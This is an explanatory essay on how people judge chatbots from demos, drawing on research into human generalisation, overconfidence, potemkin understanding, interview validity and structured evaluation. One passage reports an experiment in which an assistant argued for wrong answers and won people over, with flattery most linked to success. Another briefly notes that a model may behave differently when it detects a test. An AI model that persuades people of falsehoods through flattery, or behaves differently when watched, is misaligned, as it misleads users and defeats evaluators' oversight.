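An official trying out the benefits chatbot has a harder job than a judge in a Turing test, who only has to decide who wrote the messages. She has to infer from a handful of answers how the chatbot will handle questions she never asked. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people make that inference. People mostly make it in an orderly way, much as they would judge another person, but language models' abilities often don't follow the pattern people expect.

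### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, treat deployment as a choice based on what people infer about a model's ability from its answers. In a normal test, the questions are fixed and the score is the number the model gets right. In use, people decide which questions to give a general-purpose model, and they tend to choose those they expect it to answer correctly, based on what they have already seen it do. The researchers describe these expectations with a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), which is how likely a person thinks model f is to answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

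One consequence is that a more capable model can be less accurate in use. For example, suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Its user sees it solve advanced problems, concludes that it can do all of mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the users ask 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets 100 out of 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300.

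Whether that makes the second model a worse purchase depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs α. The first model is then worth 100 and the second 200 − 100α, so the weaker model comes out ahead whenever α is greater than 1. The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. Someone who thinks the model has a probability b of being right gains on average from using it if b − α(1 − b) is at least zero, which means

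b ≥ α / (1 + α)

This is the deployment threshold. If α is 1, the person should use the model when they are at least 50% sure it will answer correctly. The threshold rises to 90% if α is 9 and to 99% if α is 99. If a city considers wrongly turning away an eligible mother 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good, it should let the chatbot answer only the questions that the city is at least 99% sure the chatbot will get right.

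Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, with subjects ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements.

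For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would probably change people's minds, and used more of those. The model also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). For example, people may change their view of a chatbot's ability in chemistry if it gets a basic question about colour wrong, but they probably won't if it gets that question right.

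Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. A score of 1 would mean full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. At higher thresholds, confidence in wrong answers lowers the score more. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
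| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2, large | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2, small | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca, small | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at a 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, probably because a strong model gives more good answers, and each one can raise people's expectations for related questions, including some the model gets wrong. For instance, the larger Llama-2 model correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household would spend, but failed a plain arithmetic problem that people then expected it to solve.

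GPT-4's last place is less certain than its first place, because all eight scores at the 99% threshold fell between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated them from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how confident people are in answers that turn out wrong, and all eight scores imply a confidence of a little over 60%. The more important finding may therefore be how poorly people judge every model.

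The beliefs in this calculation came from the trained model, and respondents did not decide where to use any of the systems. Respondents also saw one answer at a time, while a demo provides several. All eight systems are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from 2025 or 2026. The result of a repeat is hard to predict because newer models make fewer mistakes but also give people more good answers to generalise from. Much would depend on whether the remaining mistakes occur where people expect them.

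### Tasks that are easy for people

One rule people use is that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI models. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this rule on 414 multiple-choice problems from a school mathematics study. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT was no less likely to solve the problems that people found harder.

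Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are harder for people, though their estimates of its success fell about half as steeply as other participants' estimates of a human's success. They also lost more confidence when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Someone reasoning this way would expect a model that does well on a college biology exam to have no trouble answering questions about opening hours.

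The rule can also make people too harsh. Dreyfuss and Raux collected real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had answered the wrong question. They paired answers that parents rated equally useless, but in each pair one misunderstanding was more like one a human would make. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is no help, but it seems more sensible than advice on baby food. In an experiment with 905 parents and expectant parents, those who saw the more sensible mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles 49% of the time, compared with 39% for those who saw the stranger mistakes. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so one bizarre reply in a demo could put a buyer off a good system.

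A newer experiment found much less of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not reliable.

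Diagrams may differ from mathematics problems. Another possible explanation is that participants in this experiment saw a summary of the tool's results, including its error rate, before they bid. People may rely less on which tasks failed when they can see how many did. If so, keeping a tally during a demo would be an easy improvement. The researchers chose which errors people saw, so this result should stay relevant longer than one that depends on a particular model's mistakes.

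### Long explanations and confident wording

The official could still use the chatbot safely if she could tell which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the answers.

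The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had inspired more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were unreliable, but little of it reached the reader.

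In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than an answer with only a statement of confidence. The extra length did not help people judge the answers. They favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to matter. A vendor could therefore make a chatbot look more accurate by setting it to write more.

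Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the model's answers. The researchers selected from the ratings they had already collected to simulate a system that used such phrases only when the model's internal probability was low. In this simulation, people were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they had little knowledge to fall back on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

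These models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. A good current chatbot would get far more of the city's questions right, so people's high confidence would be closer to its actual accuracy. But people might still fail to spot the few wrong answers.

Asking a chatbot what it can do is also unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated their ability to solve tasks and remained overconfident during multi-step tasks.

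Results for medical advice are somewhat more encouraging. In *But it sounded confident*, participants generally recognised a chatbot's accurate advice and often spotted inaccurate advice. They missed some errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or did not seem dangerous. Tentative phrasing made little difference, since participants rated the chatbot as confident regardless of how its advice was worded. Disclaimers made them slightly more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect varied a lot between scenarios. The weak effect of tone seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' results. Perhaps people notice a plain "I am not sure" at the start of an answer more readily than generally cautious language.

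The most worrying results come from conversations, which resemble a demo more than written explanations do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

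When participants did not learn the correct answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, which was not a reliable difference. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. People relied on the assistant heavily from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence that it was wrong, rather than building up trust gradually as they saw it give correct answers.

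The conversation itself added to the effect, because a written hint that simply gave the assistant's answer was much less persuasive. Of the tactics the researchers examined, flattery was most closely associated with success. They chose hard questions, on which an earlier group had averaged 47% accuracy. An assistant told to argue for a wrong answer is also not much like a benefits chatbot. But officials who don't know a rule, and have nobody to tell them when the chatbot is wrong, are in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

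People showed the same readiness to accept output before chatbots. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research on spreadsheets in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it.

### Potemkin understanding

A good explanation also tends to convince people that the speaker understands the subject. The city's imaginary chatbot recited the definition of a household perfectly, then wrongly counted the wages of a brother who cooked for himself. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why reciting the definition would be good evidence of understanding if a person did it.

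People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one. A teacher can therefore choose a few questions that catch all the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Formally, if F is the set of all the ways people interpret a concept, any interpretation in F that is correct on every keystone question must be correct everywhere. People often treat a clear definition as a keystone on its own.

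This works for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people. If it can make mistakes that no person would, it may answer the keystone questions correctly and still fail elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme that fitted it, and then correctly said that its words did not rhyme.

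"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples as fitting a concept or not, write their own examples, and edit examples to make them fit or not fit. After a correct definition, the average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

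*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the researchers did not give people the same test. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in humans. The post also criticises the use of Reddit posts as examples of psychological bias, and some of the models' errors there could be reasonable disagreements with the people who labelled the examples.

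Another objection is that the potemkin rates look inflated, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled some error rates so that guessing would score 1. The post corrects for this by halving all the figures, but the researchers had doubled only the classification results in that comparison. Without doubling, the error rates were about 28% for classification and 40% for writing and editing. These are high, and the critic also doubts that people who could define a concept would fail 20% to 30% of the time. But without human results, nobody can say how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is specific to models.

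The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required models to classify some examples correctly as well as give a definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further examples. If the official follows "What counts as a household?" with two or three sample families to classify, her test will be better than asking for the definition alone, but still weak.

Later models seem more consistent in some respects. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a later model built for step-by-step reasoning, did so less than 2% of the time. These rates are half the paper's scores, which are doubled. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a second test, in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and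 graded the answers.

*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) reports results for more recent models on cancer cases in which a mutation makes the tumour resistant to a drug. GPT-5 correctly stated the resistance in 74.5% of the 302 cases it answered, but still endorsed the drug in 8% of those correctly answered cases, or about 18. When it said it did not know whether there was resistance, it endorsed the drug 31% of the time. Its knowledge was therefore affecting its recommendations in the right direction, as was Claude Opus 5's. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. The gap between stating a fact and using it has evidently narrowed, but a hospital would still want to know about those 18 cases, and a demo in which GPT-5 explained drug resistance would not reveal them.

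### Four general biases

Some well-known biases could also distort what people conclude from a demo. The original experiments did not involve AI, and the evidence that these biases affect AI users is uneven.

**Confirming tests.** In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets that fitted it. Wason told them each time that the set obeyed his rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students identified the rule on their first attempt. An official who believes the chatbot is good at benefit rules might also ask only questions that she expects it to answer well. No experiment seems to have tested whether people choose demo questions this way. Such questions are still of some use, because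 a chatbot that fails at ordinary requests will fail at some of them too.

**The halo effect.** In 1920, Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality, such as physique, also tended to rate him highly on others, such as intelligence and leadership. Thorndike thought the ratings were too consistent to be plausible. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson later tested the effect by filming two interviews with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview tended to like his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating.

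There seems to be no equally direct experiment with chatbots. Longer explanations had a similar effect, raising people's estimates of accuracy even though length was unrelated to it. But Vafa and colleagues found that one good answer usually didn't change people's expectations about unrelated questions, which is evidence against a very broad halo effect.

**Belief in small samples.** In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told research psychologists about an experiment on 20 people that had produced a statistically significant result, and asked how likely a repeat with ten new people was to be significant on its own. The typical answer was 85%, but the true figure was slightly under half. Even people with statistical training expected a small sample to resemble the whole population much more closely than it does.

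Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, come closest to testing this with AI. They showed 900 people records of eight results, each a success or a failure, and told them the records came from an AI model, a human forecaster or dice. People's expectations depended most on the number of successes when they thought the source was human, least when they thought it was dice, and in between for AI. So people treat a short record as a sign of an AI system's skill. That is partly reasonable, and the researchers did not measure whether people read too much into eight results.

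**Anthropomorphism.** In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another. Later researchers found that people also apply social habits to computers while knowing that they are machines.

There is good evidence of this bias among AI users. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people a choice between a human and an AI for 60 mathematics problems and told them the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral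 "black box". The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the humanlike presentation evidently made it harder for people to accept that an AI good at hard problems could be worse than humans at easy ones.

People also expect a model to share their preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had participants make choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. A newer model might choose more as people do, but two users with opposite tastes could still each expect it to agree with them.

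How a company presents its system can add to this. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), calling a model a companion changes which mental capacities people think it has. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people expected humanlike interfaces to be better at tasks that suit human intelligence. It also describes a tendency to decide that a model either can or cannot do something, which overlooks the possibility that a chatbot might get the same question right only four times out of five.

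### Whether expertise or training helps

Experience with AI does not seem to be enough to make people judge it accurately. He et al. found no evidence that people with more AI experience predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately or projected their own preferences onto it much less. In the Turing tests, frequent chatbot users were likewise no better at spotting the machine.

Professional skill does not guarantee good judgement either. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it. *Position* (2024) argues that AI experts are also prone to anthropomorphism, partly because they are under pressure to seem competent and human experience is the easiest guide to a system nobody fully understands. This argument is theoretical and does not show how often experts make this mistake. *This human study did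 not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's on one task, researchers may wrongly expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

People can also misjudge how well they are doing with a model's help. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports on a study in which people using ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning problems than those working alone, but overestimated their scores. This matters to a buyer because the benefit of AI help depends on both people's ability and how accurate their beliefs are, as Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) found in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. An official who feels that a chatbot improved her work may be right, but still misjudge how much it helped.

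Knowing the subject probably helps more. Jones and colleagues found that the assistant was better at arguing for true answers than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Confidence is not the same as knowledge, but a caseworker who has applied a rule for years should be harder to talk out of it than a manager who has never used it. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems also resisted persuasion better.

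Warning people about a model's errors is a weak form of training. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites a study in which beginners assumed that a model's code was correct even after hearing that it might contain bugs. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest training people not to judge AI by human difficulty, but they did not test such training. Formal prediction may work better than trained intuition. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes research in Nature that profiles a model's abilities to predict whether it will succeed at unfamiliar tasks.

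The best-supported remedy is immediate feedback. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people with a good assistant trusted it more than people with a bad one only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The city could provide this feedback by having a caseworker check every reply against the rules before the official asks the next question. But each participant dealt with only one assistant, and the clearest difference was between people whose assistant was always right and people whose assistant was always wrong. A few checked conversations are enough to identify either kind. Distinguishing a chatbot that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time would take far more checked answers than most demos contain.

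## What research on job interviews shows

In an unstructured job interview, an employer asks a candidate whatever comes to mind and forms an impression. An official trying out the benefits chatbot does much the same. Researchers have spent decades comparing interview ratings with how well people later did the job. There seems to be no similar record for AI demos, so job interviews are the best-measured parallel.

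In 1979, a new law meant that the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had to find 50 more students after it had chosen its class. It took them from applicants it had rejected largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) recounts that the students initially rejected and those initially accepted did not differ meaningfully in dropout, academic results, clinical work or honours by the end of medical school and a further year of training.

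### Interviews with random answers

Dana and colleagues tested whether an interview could make a prediction worse. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for one semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, subject and courses. Before predicting, they also learned the student's average grade so far, which the researchers told them was the best statistical predictor.

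About a third of the interviewers could ask anything they liked. The rest could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Half of this second group got truthful answers throughout. For the other half, the student being interviewed switched after ten minutes to a secret rule that ignored what the question meant. The answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. A student following this rule would say yes to "Do you like hard classes?" and also to "Do you like easy classes?"

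Most of the interviewers then predicted the grades of another student they had not met. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Earlier average grade alone | 0.65 |
| Background information, no interview | 0.61 |
| Background information and any interview | 0.31 |
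| – free questions | 0.29 |
| – two-answer questions, truthful | 0.20 |
| – two-answer questions, random after the break | 0.42 |

The interviewers would have done much better by ignoring the conversation and copying down the earlier average. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good information. The differences between the three kinds of interview were small enough to be due to chance.

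Some interviewees had worried that the random answers would give them away, but those interviews went as smoothly as the others. Interviewers who got random answers rated the information as slightly more valuable (3.3 out of 4) than those who could ask anything (3.1) or who got truthful answers limited to two options (3.0), though these differences could be due to chance. People can turn almost any answer into a coherent picture of someone. Dana and colleagues describe a job candidate who impressed a panel by staying composed after arriving 25 minutes late. She had been told a later time, so she thought she was early.

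In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews in which the answers were either truthful or random throughout. They learned afterwards that half of the recordings were random and guessed which kind they had seen. They recognised 29 of 32 truthful interviews but only 13 of 32 random ones. In a third study, 57% of 169 students said that, to make an accurate prediction, they would rather have a random interview than no interview.

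The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that people overrate interviews. The first study used only seven semester averages from five interviewees. In the second, with different interviewees, the earlier average was a much poorer guide (0.37) than in the first, and predictions were about equally accurate with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). An interview probably does the most harm when the decision maker already has better evidence. A city with 1,000 scored answers from the chatbot has such evidence, and a charming half-hour demo could make its decision worse.

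Free conversation could be defended on the grounds that it can turn up a rare, decisive fact that nobody thought to ask about, such as that a chatbot insults people. Dana and colleagues accept that an interviewer who cares mainly about avoiding such disasters might reasonably tolerate a greater number of ordinary mistakes. But they doubt that interviewers can tell decisive facts from false alarms, and the panel that admired the candidate who arrived late illustrates why.

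### How well interviews predict job performance

Hiring researchers measure an interview's validity as the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. For over two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They estimated the correlation at 0.38 for unstructured interviews and 0.51 for structured ones, in which the employer fixes at least some of the questions and scoring in advance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered these estimates to 0.19 and 0.42.

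A correlation r can be converted into the chance that the better of two randomly chosen candidates in the interview is also the better one at the job. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, that chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. Roatch, in *The Science-Practice Gap*, gives the result for an unstructured interview as 56%. The table applies the formula to all four estimates.

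| Estimate | Unstructured interview | Structured interview |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.38, or 62% | 0.51, or 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.19, or 56% | 0.42, or 64% |

A bigger gap between two candidates' interview scores helps only a little. If one scores two standard deviations above the other, which is a very clear win, the chance that the higher scorer is the better worker is still only about 61% with an unstructured interview and about 74% with a structured one, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

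Most of the drop since 1998 comes from removing a statistical correction. An employer who hires only people who interviewed well never sees how the others would have done, and the narrow range of scores among those hired hides part of the relationship between interview scores and job performance. Statisticians therefore adjust the correlation upward. For the older figures, researchers calculated the adjustment from 14 of 245 studies and applied it to all of them. But most studies of hiring methods test people who already got the job in some other way, so their scores on the new test should cover nearly the full range. Without the adjustment, the estimate for unstructured interviews falls from 0.38 to 0.27. The rest of the drop, to 0.19, comes from adding a newer set of studies with poorer results.

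Some critics, including Oh, Le and Roth, think the revision goes too far. They identify conditions in which the narrowing matters even among existing staff. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only if the original hiring method was very similar to the one under study and the employer hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They think few studies fit that description. Most studies do not report how the staff were originally hired, so neither side can really settle the point.

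*Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions* calls the corrected figures unusable in practice because the corrections remove measurement flaws that real employers have to work with. Structured interviews were ahead of unstructured ones even before any correction, by 0.28 to 0.21 in the older set of studies and by 0.36 to 0.13 in the newer one. The size of the advantage is much less certain.

Structured interviews also vary widely around their average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% have correlations between 0.18 and 0.66. At the bottom of that range, a structured interview is no better than an average unstructured one, so writing out a list of questions isn't enough to get good predictions.

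### Which parts of structure help

In *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy count up to 18 elements that can make an interview structured. A typical structured interview uses six, and researchers have hardly explored how much each element contributes. There is therefore good evidence for structure as a whole, but little for most of its individual elements.

**Job analysis** means working out what the job requires before writing any questions. It has the best support of the four parts discussed here, although the evidence is indirect. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) stresses that an interview is only a method, so its results depend on whether it measures the abilities the job needs. Tests of job knowledge illustrate this. Sackett and colleagues cite a review in which such tests had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.22 with performance across 164 studies.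 Some of those studies used tests irrelevant to the job, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. In the 59 studies that used a job-specific test, the average was 0.31.

**Asking everyone the same questions** makes the answers comparable, but the questions also have to be good. Huffcutt and Murphy note that if an interviewer asks how a candidate once dealt with an angry client, some candidates will describe a typical case and others their best one. A buyer who asks a vendor to show the chatbot handling an angry resident will see its best case, which is evidence of capability but not of reliability. People are also poor judges of their own questions. In the experiments in *The illusion of validity*, putting effort into writing interview questions made people think the questions were more valid but did not make them better. An official who has worked hard on questions for the chatbot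 should probably ask a colleague to check them.

Anchored rating scales describe what a poor, adequate or excellent answer contains, so that interviewers apply the same standard. But according to Huffcutt and Murphy, candidates' attempts to make a good impression still work in structured interviews with careful scales. They imagine a brilliant tax accountant who seems distant and loses the job to someone livelier and less able. Nearly all language models seem lively in this sense, so the scale for a chatbot should list the facts an answer must contain and leave out style.

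**Independent scoring** means that each member of a panel rates the answers before anyone discusses them. OPM's *Structured interviews*, guidance from the American government's personnel office, describes this as the usual practice, with a group discussion afterwards to resolve large differences. There is little evidence on how much independent scoring adds by itself, but it takes almost no extra effort and preserves useful information. If two caseworkers score the same answer 2 and 5 out of 5, the city learns that its scoring guide is unclear, which it would miss if they talked first and settled on 4.

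### How far a chatbot resembles a candidate

A chatbot is in some ways much easier to interview than a person. An employer gets perhaps an hour with each candidate, who may be nervous or struggle to remember a good example. The city can put thousands of questions to a chatbot at low cost, start each conversation afresh and repeat any of them. It can also test the chatbot on the actual job by giving it questions that residents have already sent to the helpline.

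Employers also use work samples, which predict performance slightly less well than structured interviews do (0.33 against 0.42). Part of the reason may be that people try harder when someone is watching. Sackett and colleagues give the example of soldiers who repair a broken radio in front of an examiner. Most will do their best for an hour, but their work over a year also depends on whether they keep up that effort. A chatbot does not lose motivation over time, so a work sample should be a better guide to its later performance, provided that the vendor does not change the version and the model does not behave differently because it detects the test.

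The vendor can also copy the chatbot exactly, so every resident gets the system that the city tested, whereas the city learns nothing about one clerk by interviewing another. But the copies also share the same faults. A chatbot that misunderstands a rule may do so in every conversation where that rule comes up, while ten clerks will misunderstand different rules and colleagues may catch some of their mistakes.

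The analogy with job interviews is weakest on how closely skills go together. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and interviewers pick up some of this general ability. Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation of 0.38 between ratings in unstructured interviews and scores on cognitive tests. An employer may therefore learn a little about how quickly someone will master the benefit rules, even from a rambling conversation about football. Language models also differ in general ability, and a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. But a model's abilities can be very uneven by human standards, as with the agent that handled most retail tasks but very few car insurance ones.

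The validity of a demo could be higher or lower than 0.19, and it would depend on which systems the buyer was comparing. For example, if a city invites three vendors and all three chatbots give fluent, correct answers for half an hour, the city cannot tell them apart from the demos, however much the systems differ on harder questions. A job interview would have the same problem if every candidate were an excellent talker.

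### A job interview for an AI system

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, takes the comparison with hiring literally in *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (One Useful Thing, November 2025). He argues that companies choose models by public benchmarks that have little bearing on their own work. He thinks individuals can get by with their impressions, and his own tests have included asking image models for an otter on a plane. But he thinks an organisation that will use a model for thousands of tasks should write realistic scenarios from its own work, run each several times, have experts assess the results and compare models directly.

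For GDPval, a study by OpenAI, experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own fields that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other experts then did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI. Grading took over an hour per question. The best models of the time beat people at software development and personal financial advice but lost easily to pharmacists and industrial engineers, so an interview about software would have been a poor way to judge whether a model could do a pharmacist's work.

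Mollick also tested the models' judgement by giving several of them a pitch for GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asking each one ten times to rate the idea from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but ratings differed widely between models, and most models rated the idea higher than Mollick, who would have given it a 2 at best. A company that asks a model for advice on hundreds of ideas would want to know if it tends to score them three or four points higher than another model would. But Mollick used only one pitch, and it would take many different pitches to show that one model generally gives higher ratings.

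As a structured interview, the proposal does well on two of the four parts. Scenarios from the organisation's own work serve as the job analysis, and every model gets the same ones. Organisations can also repeat the scenarios in a way that no employer can with a person. GDPval's blind grading is also an improvement on most job interviews, where the interviewer can see and hear the candidate. But the One Useful Thing article does not tell organisations to write down what a good answer contains, have experts score separately or set a pass mark before they see the results. Without those steps, a panel of experts could still favour an answer because it is well written.

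The city could fill these gaps with fairly little work. For each benefits question, a caseworker would list the facts a correct answer must include and the errors that would fail it. Two other caseworkers would then score every answer separately, without knowing which system wrote it. Mollick expects organisations to repeat their interviews several times a year as new models appear. A written scoring guide would let the city compare this year's chatbot with last year's by the same criteria.

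## Whether pooling many informal judgements helps

An organisation with no time to write scenarios and scoring guides can consult public rankings of models. These rankings are based on thousands of votes from people who put a question to two models and pick the answer they like better. Each vote comes from a very short informal demo, and pooling the votes removes some of the faults of a single demo but not others.

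A voter's opinion combines the real quality of the answer, any bias that most voters share, and that voter's individual error. Averaging n votes shrinks the individual errors in proportion to 1/√n, because they partly cancel out, but leaves the shared bias unchanged. Suppose two benefits chatbots are equally accurate, but one writes longer answers and voters pick the longer answer 60% of the time. After ten votes, the wordier chatbot has a 63% chance of holding a majority. After 1,000 votes, it is almost certain to hold one, and the city would seem to have overwhelming evidence of a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

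Votes also cover only the questions that voters ask. If hardly any voters have irregular earnings, even a million votes would reveal little about how a chatbot responds to people who do.

### What vibe-testing picks up

The best argument for informal testing is that it measures something real that benchmarks leave out. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical people. 82% had vibe-tested models, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their own work. People who answer a survey about testing models are probably more interested in it than most users, so these percentages don't describe users in general.

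The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They concluded that vibe-testers personalise both the prompts they try and the standards they judge by, which benchmarks normally fix.

To test whether this matters, they invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and took programming problems from existing benchmarks. A model rewrote each problem as each user might have phrased it. As a control, other versions changed the wording without adding anything about the user. Model judges then compared two systems' answers from the user's point of view. If only one system's code worked, that system won automatically, so the user's taste affected only the remaining cases. The table shows the share of comparisons on one benchmark that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model.

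| Invented user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

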